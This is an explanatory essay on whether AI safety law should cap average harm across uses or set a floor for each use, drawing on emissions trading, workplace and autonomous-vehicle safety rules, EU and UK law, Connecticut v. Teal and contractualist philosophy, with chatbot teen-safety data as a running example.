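# Should AI safety regulation permit averaging and offsetting across uses?

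## How averaging, trading and offsetting work

A regulator can limit the harm from each product, plant or activity separately, or it can limit the sum or average across them and let each firm choose where to make its reductions. American environmental law has used the second approach since the 1970s, under names such as fleet averages, bubbles, tradable permits and offsets. Safety rules for artificial intelligence raise the same choice, because one AI model can serve many purposes, some far more dangerous than others. No AI law has yet adopted a full scheme for averaging or trading harm, so most of the evidence on how one would work comes from pollution control and applies to AI only by inference.

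In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot ChatGPT for teenagers, which *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as having stronger built-in protections. OpenAI's software moves anyone it classifies as under 18 into this version. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, partly because conversations about suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts set off no alerts. The rating covers only that age group, so it would stand even if the chatbot were very safe for everybody else.

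Suppose a firm's chatbot handles 100 million sessions a month, 95 million with adults and 5 million with teenagers. Harm follows 1 in every 100,000 adult sessions and 10 in every 100,000 teenage ones. That makes 950 harmed adults and 500 harmed teenagers, or 1.45 harms per 100,000 sessions overall. If the law allows 2 per 100,000 across all sessions, the firm complies, and would still comply if the teenage rate rose to 21. If the law applies that limit to each group separately, the firm is in breach and must cut the teenage rate by four-fifths. But a limit on each group does not always prevent more harm than an overall limit. Cutting the teenage rate to 2 would spare 400 people a month, while halving the adult rate would spare 475. If halving the adult rate also cost less, a firm facing a tighter overall limit would do that first.

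A *use* is a distinct purpose for which a firm deploys an AI system to an identifiable group of people, such as companionship chat for teenagers in this example. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful outcomes divided by a measure of activity, such as sessions, decisions or miles. An *aggregate target* limits total or average harm across many uses and lets the firm choose where to reduce it. A *per-use floor* is a minimum level of safety that each use must meet, whatever the average.

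### The terms and where they come from

*Averaging* lets a firm make up for worse results in some of its products or uses with better results in others. Under the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards, for example, a carmaker's passenger cars must average a set number of miles per gallon, so the company can sell an inefficient model if it also sells enough efficient ones.

A *bubble* applies the idea to a single site. The regulator sets one limit for a plant's total emissions, as if the plant were under a dome with a single chimney. The US Environmental Protection Agency allowed this at industrial plants from the late 1970s. A steelworks, for example, could leave emissions from one stack unchanged and make deeper cuts at another where cuts cost less.

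With *trading*, a firm that beats its target sells the surplus to a firm that misses its own. The best-known case is the market Congress set up in 1990 for sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The law capped what coal-burning power plants could emit each year and let them buy and sell permits under the cap. The program also allowed *banking*, which means saving a surplus for a later period. A power company with spare permits in 1996 could hold them and emit more in 2001.

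An *offset* is a credit for reducing harm or producing a benefit outside the regulated activity, which a firm uses to be allowed to cause harm within it. For example, a developer who fills in a marsh to build houses can buy credits from a company that has restored wetland somewhere else. (Such a company is called a mitigation "bank", a term unrelated to "banking" permits, which means saving them for later.) Offsets depend on *additionality*, the condition that the credited reduction would not have happened without the credit. If the company sells credits for preserving a marsh that nobody was going to drain, the developer's marsh is lost with no gain elsewhere to make up for it.

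Some pollution laws allow no averaging, trading or offsetting and require every plant to comply on its own. The main example in *Regulatory Trading* (2023), law professor David Weisbach's survey of these markets, is the Clean Air Act's rules on hazardous air pollutants. Trading in such pollutants would probably create *hot spots*, places or groups where harm is concentrated because the rule fixes the total but not its location. The AI counterpart of these rules would be a per-use floor, which every use would have to meet on its own. A *backstop limit* is a compromise that permits averaging but caps the harm rate in any one use. Fuel-economy law has a similar limit. A carmaker may buy credits from a rival, but it cannot use them to let its own average fall below a statutory minimum.

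### Two polluters

The argument for flexibility is mainly about cost. Weisbach illustrates it with two imaginary plants, High and Low, that each emit 100 units of carbon dioxide. The government wants to halve their total emissions to 100 units. Removing a unit costs High more than Low, perhaps because Low can switch fuels more easily. The cheapest way to reach the target is for Low to make more of the cuts, until removing one more unit would cost both plants the same. In Weisbach's example, Low then emits 25 units and High emits 75.

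A government that knew both plants' costs could order that split. Usually it does not know them, because they depend on local details that plant operators can see and officials cannot. It may also have to treat two similar plants alike, for reasons of fairness or law. So it gives each plant permits for 50 units and lets them trade. Low can remove one more unit for less than High pays to remove its last one, so Low removes it and sells High the spare permit at a price between the two costs. Low now emits 49 units and High 51, both are better off, and the total is still 100. They keep trading until no profitable trade remains, which happens when Low emits 25 units and High 75.

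Weisbach's example has no prices, but a simple cost schedule reproduces its result. Suppose Low's first unit of reduction costs $1, its second $2, its third $3 and so on, while High's cost $3, $6, $9 and so on. If both plants cut 50 units, Low's last unit costs $50 and High's $150, and the whole reduction costs $5,100. If Low cuts 75 and High cuts 25, the last unit costs $75 at each plant and the total falls to $3,825. Emissions fall by 100 units either way, but the second split saves the companies a quarter of the cost.

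No official needed to see either plant's cost schedule. Each manager compares the plant's cost of cutting emissions with the price of a permit, cuts where that is cheaper, and otherwise buys permits. The regulator still needs to know how large total emissions should be and how much each plant actually emits. The European Union runs its carbon market this way across roughly 11,000 sources.

The same logic applies within one company, where no money changes hands. An AI developer probably knows better than any agency whether another month of safety work would prevent more harm in medical triage or in companionship chat. An aggregate target lets the developer act on that knowledge, while per-use minimums let it do so only once every use meets its minimum.

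### Five conditions

Carbon dioxide is unusually well suited to averaging, trading and offsetting, and Weisbach uses its example to derive five conditions that favor trading. If one or more of them fails, trading becomes a less attractive way to regulate, but it may still be workable.

The harm should be *well mixed*, meaning that it does the same damage wherever it comes from. A ton of carbon dioxide from a power plant in Ohio warms the planet as much as a ton from cars in China. Weisbach then changes the example to a toxic chemical that kills plants and animals near its source and is safe only up to 50 units in an area. The equal split keeps both neighborhoods safe, but the money-saving trade leaves High's neighbors with 75 units, which is above the safe limit.

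The thing being traded should be *measurable*. All regulation needs some measurement, but trading changes what officials have to observe. An inspector can enforce a rule that requires a certain filter by checking for the filter, but enforcing a trade in emissions requires measuring the emissions. The flood control or wildlife habitat that a marsh provides is hard to quantify, so wetland markets often count acres instead, even though equal acres can provide very unequal benefits.

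The *marginal cost* of reducing the harm (the cost of removing one more unit) should vary substantially between sources. If High and Low had the same costs, the equal split would already be the cheapest, and trading would save nothing. Trading also needs a deep and liquid *market*, with enough buyers and sellers and a price everyone can see. Many water pollution trading schemes have seen few trades or become largely inactive. Finally, there should be few *moral* objections to buying and selling the thing, and few *market failures*. Carbon meets this condition fairly easily. Weisbach points out that even the philosopher Michael Sandel, a general skeptic of markets, does not object to trading it.

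Weisbach also asks whether trading could extend to workplace and product safety, which are closer to AI than smokestack pollution is. A developer that only averages across its own uses needs no outside buyer, so the condition about deep markets does not apply. The other conditions still apply. Mixing looks the hardest to meet, because when a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager bad advice, the harm is not spread thinly across all users.

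### What an AI rule could average

A law requiring developers to keep their average harm low would need, above all, to specify what is being averaged. There are at least six options, and each is a different policy.

The first kind of averaging is across sessions. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day with ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average is no reassurance to the parent of a heavy user. If long conversations are riskier than short ones, a rule that pools all sessions lets many brief homework questions offset a small number of very harmful ones.

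Pooling *user groups* is the case of the adults and teenagers above. Pooling *applications* lets a firm offset a poor record in medical triage with a good one in coding help. Pooling *models* resembles the carmaker's fleet, with a newer, safer system making up for an older one still in service. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in a test on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard 91% of the time and its predecessor met it 77% of the time. If a rule had required 80% on that test and allowed averaging across models, a developer using each model for half its traffic could have complied with an average of 84% and kept the older one running indefinitely.

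If the pool includes several *developers*, the result is trading. A company that does better than the standard requires can sell its surplus to one that falls short, whose customers then face more risk. Pooling several *years* is called banking. A good record in 2026 would allow a developer a worse one in 2027, when the people harmed may be different.

Even a strict per-use floor averages across different users. A floor for teenage companionship chat still pools thirteen-year-olds with seventeen-year-olds, and teenagers in crisis with teenagers who are bored. Supporters of floors and supporters of averages therefore disagree about where pooling should stop, and how much pooling a floor allows depends largely on how narrowly the law defines a use.

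### Limits on the rate and limits on the total

A regulator must also choose between limiting the rate of harm and limiting the total. Pollution law does both. The sulfur dioxide program capped total emissions. The fuel-economy standards set a figure in miles per gallon but don't limit the number of cars or how far people drive, so Americans could burn more gasoline while every manufacturer complied. The formula for converting fuel-economy credits also uses assumed lifetime distances rather than actual ones. Weisbach gives these as 195,264 miles for a car and 225,000 for a light truck.

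The gap between the two kinds of limit matters a great deal for products that grow as fast as chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* (2025), so the share came to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's later statements on the subject do not update the 0.15% figure. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million, and in May its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) said only that serious safety situations are "rare". In late September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure that appears to cover all the company's products. If the same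 share held across that whole base, it would come to 1.8 million people.

Under a limit on the rate, nothing has changed, because the share is still 0.15%. Under a limit on the total, the count has risen by half, and holding it at 1.2 million would mean cutting the share to 0.10%. Neither rule is obviously right. A rate limit lets total harm grow with the number of users, but a cap on the total could force a growing service to turn people away, including people who would then use something worse.

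A rate also depends on its denominator. OpenAI reported in the same release that 0.05% of *messages* contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A rate per message falls when people send more messages about unrelated topics, such as recipes, even though this makes no one in distress safer.

The 0.15% figure counts distressed users, not harms caused by the model. Some of those people would have been in the same state without a chatbot, and the conversation may have helped others. A legal limit on the figure would therefore penalize a company for attracting distressed people, whether or not its product treated them well. The figure is also rough. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that its detection system accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. The rate at which the model's replies fall short of the company's own standard is closer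 to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimated that its update had cut that rate by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not publish the rate itself. The clinicians who graded replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

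## The case for aggregate harm targets

Supporters of an aggregate target judge safety rules by the total number of people hurt. Money for safety is limited, so a dollar spent where it prevents little harm can't be spent where it would prevent more. In their view, a minimum standard for every use leads to more deaths whenever it diverts money from uses where it would save more lives, even if it makes the worst use safer.

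### Where the next dollar goes

American workplace rules suggest that regulation can direct spending far from where it would do the most good. Weisbach cites estimates of the rules' cost per life saved, in 2002 dollars: about $100,000 for the standards on respiratory protection, logging and electrical safety, $77 million for the arsenic standard and $78 billion for the formaldehyde standard. At $100,000 per life, the $77 million that saves one life under the arsenic standard would save 770.

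These numbers are controversial. They build on a table by John Morrall, an official in the federal office that reviews regulations. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that his original list included rules that agencies had rejected or never adopted, but the version Weisbach uses covers only final rules. Each figure is also an average for a whole rule, so we can't tell from it how many lives another dollar for respirators would save once most workers who need respirators have them. But even if the ratio of the arsenic standard's cost per life saved to that of the cheapest rules were a hundred times too large, the arsenic standard would still cost more than seven times as much per life.

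Weisbach traces part of the problem to rules that prescribe methods. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most private workplaces, requires ladder rungs to be ten to fourteen inches apart and sets similarly detailed rules for railings and complex machines. It inspects about 1% of employers a year. Workplace deaths have fallen more slowly since Congress passed the governing statute in 1970 than they did before.

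Under his alternative, OSHA would set a maximum level of expected harm for an industry and let employers decide how to stay below it. A factory could space its ladder rungs fifteen inches apart if it made some other machine safer to compensate. Employers below the maximum could sell "safety credits" to employers above it, which would give everyone a reason to look for cheaper protections. Inspectors could spend less time on ladders and more on deaths and injuries, which employers already have to report.

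Weisbach makes a similar proposal for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration now specifies seatbelts, windshield wipers and brake hoses in almost blueprint-level detail. It could instead set one safety goal, as the fuel-economy standards do for mileage, and let carmakers trade credits. But carmakers don't control the weather or how their customers drive. A goal of deaths per mile would be steadier than a cap on total deaths, but the rate can still jump for the whole industry at once, as it did in 2020, and there might then be no credits for sale. Weisbach suggests that banking credits, borrowing them from future years or drawing on a government reserve could smooth out bad years.

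Weisbach has more serious doubts about workplaces. One reason to regulate safety at work is that workers can't judge the dangers well. Trading would make some firms riskier than others, and workers wouldn't demand higher pay for the risk if they didn't know which firms those were. The riskier firms might also employ the people with the least bargaining power. Weisbach replies that the government could publish all sales of credits, that even the riskier firms might be safer than they are now, and that the law could forbid trading below a minimum level of safety. He still concedes that trading may conflict with the central reason for regulating workplaces. With cars, he worries that cheap models would become less safe, though the alternative makes poorer buyers pay more for safer ones. On balance, he calls safety trading "relatively promising".

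His worry about information applies more strongly to AI. A roofer can inspect a ladder, but a parent choosing a chatbot has no comparable way to judge how often it fails teenagers in distress, and a low average across all its uses could hide a high failure rate in that one. Under an aggregate target for AI, firms would therefore need to publish harm rates for each use, even if the law let them average those rates.

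### The cost of waiting

A strict standard can also lead to deaths by keeping a useful system off the market. The best-known estimate of such deaths concerns driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, compared allowing the cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

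Kalra and Groves (2017) made the comparison with a model they describe in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user enters assumptions about how much people would drive without automated cars, how fast ordinary cars become safer, how quickly automated cars spread and how much extra travel they cause. The user also enters how safe automated cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars already sold. The model uses these inputs to estimate deaths for each year with and without automation, but does not forecast the inputs themselves.

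RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares releasing self-driving cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect, under 500 combinations of assumptions. In one example, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across all 500 combinations, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run, and at best the two policies came out about even.

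Part of this result holds without a model. Cars that are 10% safer than the average driver, and replace average drivers mile for mile, save lives from the first day. (If people travelled over 11% more as a result, the extra miles would cancel the gain.) The rest depends on how the cars learn. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars improve mainly by driving, so a wide release makes them safer sooner. Waiting would do little harm only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

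The study is now dated, since the 2020 launch in its first scenario never took place and its learning assumption looks weaker than it did. Waymo, a robotaxi company, has since reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles, roughly the distance Americans drive in ten minutes. Kalra did not favor releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She said a bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and that the right answer was "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

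Whether the argument applies to AI depends on whether a developer can release some uses without the others. If a medical model triages adults well but infants poorly, a per-use floor still lets the developer release the adult version while improving the infant version. A floor delays every use only when the uses can't be released separately, as with a general chatbot that anyone can ask anything. Blocking a use can also do harm if, for example, the parents of a sick infant have nobody better to ask at night.

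A related proposal covers liability after a crash, when a lawyer would normally ask what the driver did wrong. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2017 that for automated vehicles the fleet's record is better evidence, because one operating system in effect drives every car. Under his proposal, a manufacturer would meet its duty to design reasonably safe software if testing before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers of the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the annual insurance premium. It would remain liable for malfunctions and for designs that failed to treat passengers and bystanders equally.

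Geistfeld's reasoning fits a chatbot in one respect, because a single model also answers millions of people. But a fleet of cars does one job, and crashes per mile are a natural measure of how well it does that job. A general-purpose model does many jobs, so somebody must decide how to combine errors as different as a missed heart attack and a faulty line of code before the model has an overall record.

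### The British test

Britain has written an aggregate aim into law, together with a stricter one. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without such vehicles. The second aim is almost purely an aggregate test, because only the overall result counts.

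*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper the government published in June 2026, contains draft principles that set the standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would permit a higher one. This standard is already above the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. The argument against a higher standard is that extra requirements would slow authorization and delay the safety benefits, which is similar to Kalra and Groves's argument. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had said the standard was too low for machines this capable.

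One respondent, and one member of the public at a government research workshop, had also suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The British government declined because early fleets will be too small to yield statistically significant results, collision records from some police forces are unreliable, and crash figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorize a vehicle. Officials would instead test a vehicle's behavior before authorizing it, including how well it spots hazards and obeys traffic rules. The government would report each year on the performance of the whole fleet and use the results to check its policy.

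The draft also restricts how the total may improve. Self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose a fleet prevented 100 car passenger deaths a year but caused 20 more cyclist deaths. Road safety would improve overall, as the Act requires, but the fleet would probably breach this principle.

The draft is not yet final. The consultation closed on September 9, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The next day, the industry body ITS UK published its support for the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement, and the government cannot authorize vehicles under the Act until the statement takes effect. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* (2025)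 gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

London has little local evidence on the safety of driverless cars. Nobody had launched a driverless passenger service in Europe when the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* appeared in October 2026. The committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads. An average over one set of journeys may be a poor guide to another set, which is a problem for any rule that relies on averages.

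### Which errors to accept

The scale of content moderation provides an argument for aggregate targets. A social media company makes so many decisions about posts that some will be wrong whatever its rules are. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek therefore argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) against judging the system one post at a time, as if each were a separate court case. The people who write the rules have to decide which kinds of error they prefer and how many they will tolerate.

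Suppose a service screens 10 million posts a day, 10,000 of which incite violence. On a strict setting, its software removes 9,000 of those and 50,000 harmless posts. On a lenient setting, it removes 7,000 and 5,000 harmless posts. The strict setting makes 51,000 mistakes a day and the lenient one 8,000, but the lenient one leaves up three times as many posts that incite violence. No setting eliminates both kinds of mistake, so someone has to decide how many of each to accept, and a rule that treats every failure as a violation only obscures that decision.

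AI developers face the same trade-off when they decide how readily a chatbot should refuse a medical question or alert a parent. A single shocking transcript is weak evidence about which setting is better, because a different setting would have produced different transcripts, some equally shocking. Supporters of aggregate targets conclude that regulators should look at rates of harm.

Douek's point seems right as an argument against a standard of zero failures, but it doesn't establish that the rates should be pooled so that a low error rate for adults can make up for a high one for teenagers. A regulator can accept that every use will have some failures and still limit each use to 2 per 100,000.

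### Leaving the method open

AI changes quickly, which gives regulators a reason to specify results and leave the methods to others. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) offers the most developed scheme of this kind. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic, which such a scheme might regulate. They argue that governments struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements, and that when governments hand that job to industry standards bodies, private companies end up making choices about values that the public should make.

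Hadfield and Clark propose that a government set the results it wants, such as a maximum frequency of fraudulent transactions or a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" in automated vehicles. It would license and audit private regulators, which would have to show that their methods achieve those results. Banks, carmakers and other companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. A private regulator for banks might build software that constantly samples transactions and checks how a bank's AI handled them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools like this than a government agency would.

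The idea first circulated in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. A detailed rule written then about how to build such models safely would not have anticipated AI agents or widely available video generation, but a limit on the rate of fraud would still make sense today. Weisbach makes a similar complaint about ladder rungs.

Like Douek's argument, this one gives a reason to measure outcomes but no reason for or against pooling them. Most of the outcomes Hadfield and Clark mention each concern a single activity, such as banking or hiring, so a government could use their scheme to enforce a separate floor for each. One of their examples is a ban on hiring practices that have an unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups. An employer could not comply with that ban by achieving a good average. They also acknowledge that regulatory markets will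 not suit every circumstance.

### Whether everyone gains in advance

Supporters of averaging can answer the objection that it sacrifices some people for others. If, when society chooses the rule, people don't know which uses of AI they will depend on, each of them faces the average risk, so a rule that lowers the average improves everyone's prospects. Some will still come to harm, but they too had better odds under that rule than under the alternative.

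The reply relies on people facing similar risks. In the earlier example, a chatbot has a harm rate of 1 per 100,000 sessions for adults and 10 per 100,000 for teenagers. Cutting the teenage rate to 2 leaves 1,050 people harmed each month, while halving the adult rate leaves 975. A person equally likely to be in any of those sessions should prefer to halve the adult rate, since that makes the risk about 7% lower. But a fifteen-year-old should prefer to cut the teenage rate, since her risk would be five times as high if the adult rate were halved instead.

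The argument fails if people differ even modestly in *s*, the share of their sessions that take place before the age of 18. A person's risk per 100,000 sessions is 1 + *s* if the firm cuts the teenage rate and 0.5 + 9.5*s* if it halves the adult rate. The two are equal when *s* is about 5.9%. Anyone with a larger share faces more risk if the firm halves the adult rate, and the share across all users is already 5%.

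With these numbers, the risks don't even out over a lifetime, even though everyone is young once. Someone who used the chatbot equally often from thirteen to eighty would have about 7.5% of her sessions as a teenager, and would be safer over her whole life if the firm cut the teenage rate. Some differences never even out. For example, a person whose first language the model handles badly will probably still speak it in ten years.

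People must also share in the benefits. Road traffic comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, because most drivers are sometimes pedestrians, and a safer fleet protects people who never ride in it. A teenager who relies on a companionship chatbot benefits much less from improvements to a coding assistant. If the developer saves money by meeting an average instead of a minimum standard for each use, it could share some of the savings through lower prices or a compensation fund, but an aggregate target alone doesn't require it to.

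## The case for a minimum standard in every use

Supporters of a minimum standard in every use focus on the individual who is harmed. Imagine that a companionship chatbot encourages a fifteen-year-old to harm herself, and her parents ask the developer why it released the product in that state. The developer answers that its coding assistant is exceptionally safe, so the users of all its products, taken together, suffer less harm than the law allows. That may be true, but it gives the parents no reason to accept what happened to their daughter, who never used the coding assistant and didn't benefit from its safety.

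The best-known theory behind this reaction is contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the burden it would place on one person with the burden the alternatives would place on every other person individually. In Scanlon's example, a technician is trapped in a television transmitter and receiving painful shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

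By the same reasoning, saving a minute for each of a billion coding users couldn't justify leaving a chatbot dangerous to suicidal teenagers. But an aggregate target often weighs serious injuries against other serious injuries, and in those cases the theory supports minimum standards less clearly. Scanlon allows the number of people affected to decide between equal losses. A rescuer who can save either one stranger or two should save the two, since otherwise the second of them could object that his life had made no difference to the decision.

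### Before or after the event

A developer deciding how to spend its safety budget doesn't know who will be hurt. Contractualists therefore disagree about whether to consider a person's complaint about the risk she faces beforehand (*ex ante*) or about the harm she suffers (*ex post*).

Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a million children a month of illness but kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. Beforehand, each child accepts a one-in-a-million chance of death to avoid a month of illness, so none has much to complain about. But if we judge the vaccine by its outcome, one child has lost her life so that others could avoid a month in bed. Contractualists who judge it this way would have to forbid it, because they don't add up the benefits to different children.

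James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, argues that contractualists face a dilemma. They struggle to justify the risks of most public policies if they consider actual outcomes, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that judging policies by their expected outcomes, the *ex ante* view, has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge afterwards instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why society owes compensation to people injured by useful but risky practices, because if each of them accepted a fair gamble, it is hard to say what they are owed when they lose.

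The two views disagree about averaging in the earlier example, where a developer could either cut the teenage harm rate from 10 to 2 per 100,000 sessions or halve the adult rate from 1 to 0.5. Helping the adults would leave each teenager facing 8 more harms per 100,000 sessions than she needed to, while helping the teenagers would leave each adult facing 0.5 more. If complaints are judged beforehand, a teenager's is sixteen times as strong as that of an adult who uses the chatbot equally often, so the developer should protect the teenagers, even though 75 more people will be hurt each month. If complaints are judged afterwards, somebody suffers the same injury whichever group the developer helps. If the choice between equal losses should then depend on how many people suffer them, the developer should help the adults, as it would under an aggregate target.

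The *ex post* view, which seems more attentive to victims, supports a minimum standard when the harms differ greatly in seriousness, but not always. A developer couldn't defend leaving teenagers at risk of suicide by pointing to the thousands of people it had saved from bad tax advice.

The *ex ante* view supports separate limits for teenagers and adults more directly, but it depends on what the developer knows. If the developer never recorded anyone's age, every user would appear to face the average risk of 1.45 per 100,000, and teenagers would have no special complaint. A rule shouldn't reward a developer for failing to investigate. Contractualists can answer that a developer must count the risks it could reasonably have discovered, but then someone has to decide how much investigation to require. Teenagers in crisis face more risk than other teenagers, and the risk varies among them too.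 The theory gives a reason to stop pooling people whose risks plainly differ, but it doesn't settle how many groups the law should recognize.

### A fair total and an unfair test

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a good overall result excuses a bad component. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's welfare agency had worked as supervisors for almost two years on provisional promotions. To keep the job, they had to pass a written test, and all four failed. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The four employees sued, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and was unrelated to the job.

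About a month before the trial, the state chose its permanent supervisors from the people who had passed. It promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white ones, using what an appeals court described as an affirmative-action program. Those promotions went to 22.9% of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 13.5% of the white ones. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

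The justices rejected the state's argument by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on a clause that forbids employers to deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race. Promoting eleven other Black candidates did nothing for the four who had failed. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs, but it couldn't rely on what it had done for other people.

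Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that since the plaintiffs had used group statistics to show that the test was unfair, the state should have been allowed to answer with group statistics about the whole process. He also warned that the ruling might lead employers to hire fewer minority candidates, because an employer could abolish the pass mark, make the test score one part of an overall decision, and hire minorities only in proportion to their numbers. Had Connecticut promoted Black candidates in proportion to their share of the Black and white candidates, about 7 would have become supervisors instead of 11.

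Powell's warning matters for AI because a developer subject to a minimum standard for medical advice might likewise merge its medical product into a general assistant. The standard would then have to apply to medical conversations wherever they took place.

Connecticut v. Teal is a weaker precedent for safety law than it first appears. Justice Brennan relied on the words of one clause and conceded that the neighboring clause, on its own, might have supported the state's focus on overall results. Discrimination is also a particular kind of wrong, and a legislature could protect individuals from it absolutely while still averaging accident risks. The case does show that a law can treat a good total as irrelevant to an individual's claim without ignoring totals altogether. Under federal guidelines at the time, agencies usually took no enforcement action against an employer whose overall results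 were fair, but a rejected applicant could still sue. Similarly, an AI law could have a regulator monitor overall results while letting injured users sue over the particular product.

### Each hazard and the whole

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses one by one. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses, and has no mechanism for offsetting a bad record in one use with a good record in another. The list includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification starts with the system's intended purpose, as specified by the provider. The same model can therefore be high-risk in a product that screens job applicants but not in one that suggests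 recipes.

The newest bans, which apply from December 2, 2026, come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The company can't offset a violation with the harmless images its system produces, however many there are. But a company with reasonable safeguards doesn't break the law every time one image gets through, so even this ban doesn't require zero failures.

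Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, is the central provision for high-risk uses. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Under paragraph 5, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider's measures must make both the residual risk from "each hazard" and the system's "overall residual risk" acceptable.

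The test for each hazard and the overall test catch different failures. A hiring tool might never leak applicants' medical records but often reject people who took time off work for cancer treatment. It would fail the first test, because each hazard has to be acceptable and excellent security can't make up for unfair rejections. Another tool might have forty minor faults, each tolerable alone, that together spoil one application in five. It could pass the first test and still fail the overall test.

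Paragraph 5 is still a weaker minimum standard than it sounds. It gives no number and doesn't specify who judges what is acceptable. It also applies to hazards rather than groups of people, so a risk might be acceptable across all applicants and still be high for deaf ones. Another paragraph requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it sets no separate limit for them. The list of high-risk uses doesn't name companionship chat. Minimum standards protect people only in the uses that legislators thought to include, and even some listed uses can qualify for exemptions.

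No one has yet seen how well the provision works, either. The July amendments postponed the high-risk requirements for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 9, but they direct the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it can limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 9's, because a product's own safety law already protects people at least as well.

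### Careless driving with a good record

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the fullest case against judging a technology by its average alone. Driverless-car companies usually argue that their cars are safe enough if they cause less harm per mile than human drivers do. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman agrees that the cars must meet this standard but argues that meeting it isn't enough. He imagines that driverless cars replace every human driver and cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, killed by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that few people would call such cars acceptably safe, even though they would save 30,000 lives a year.

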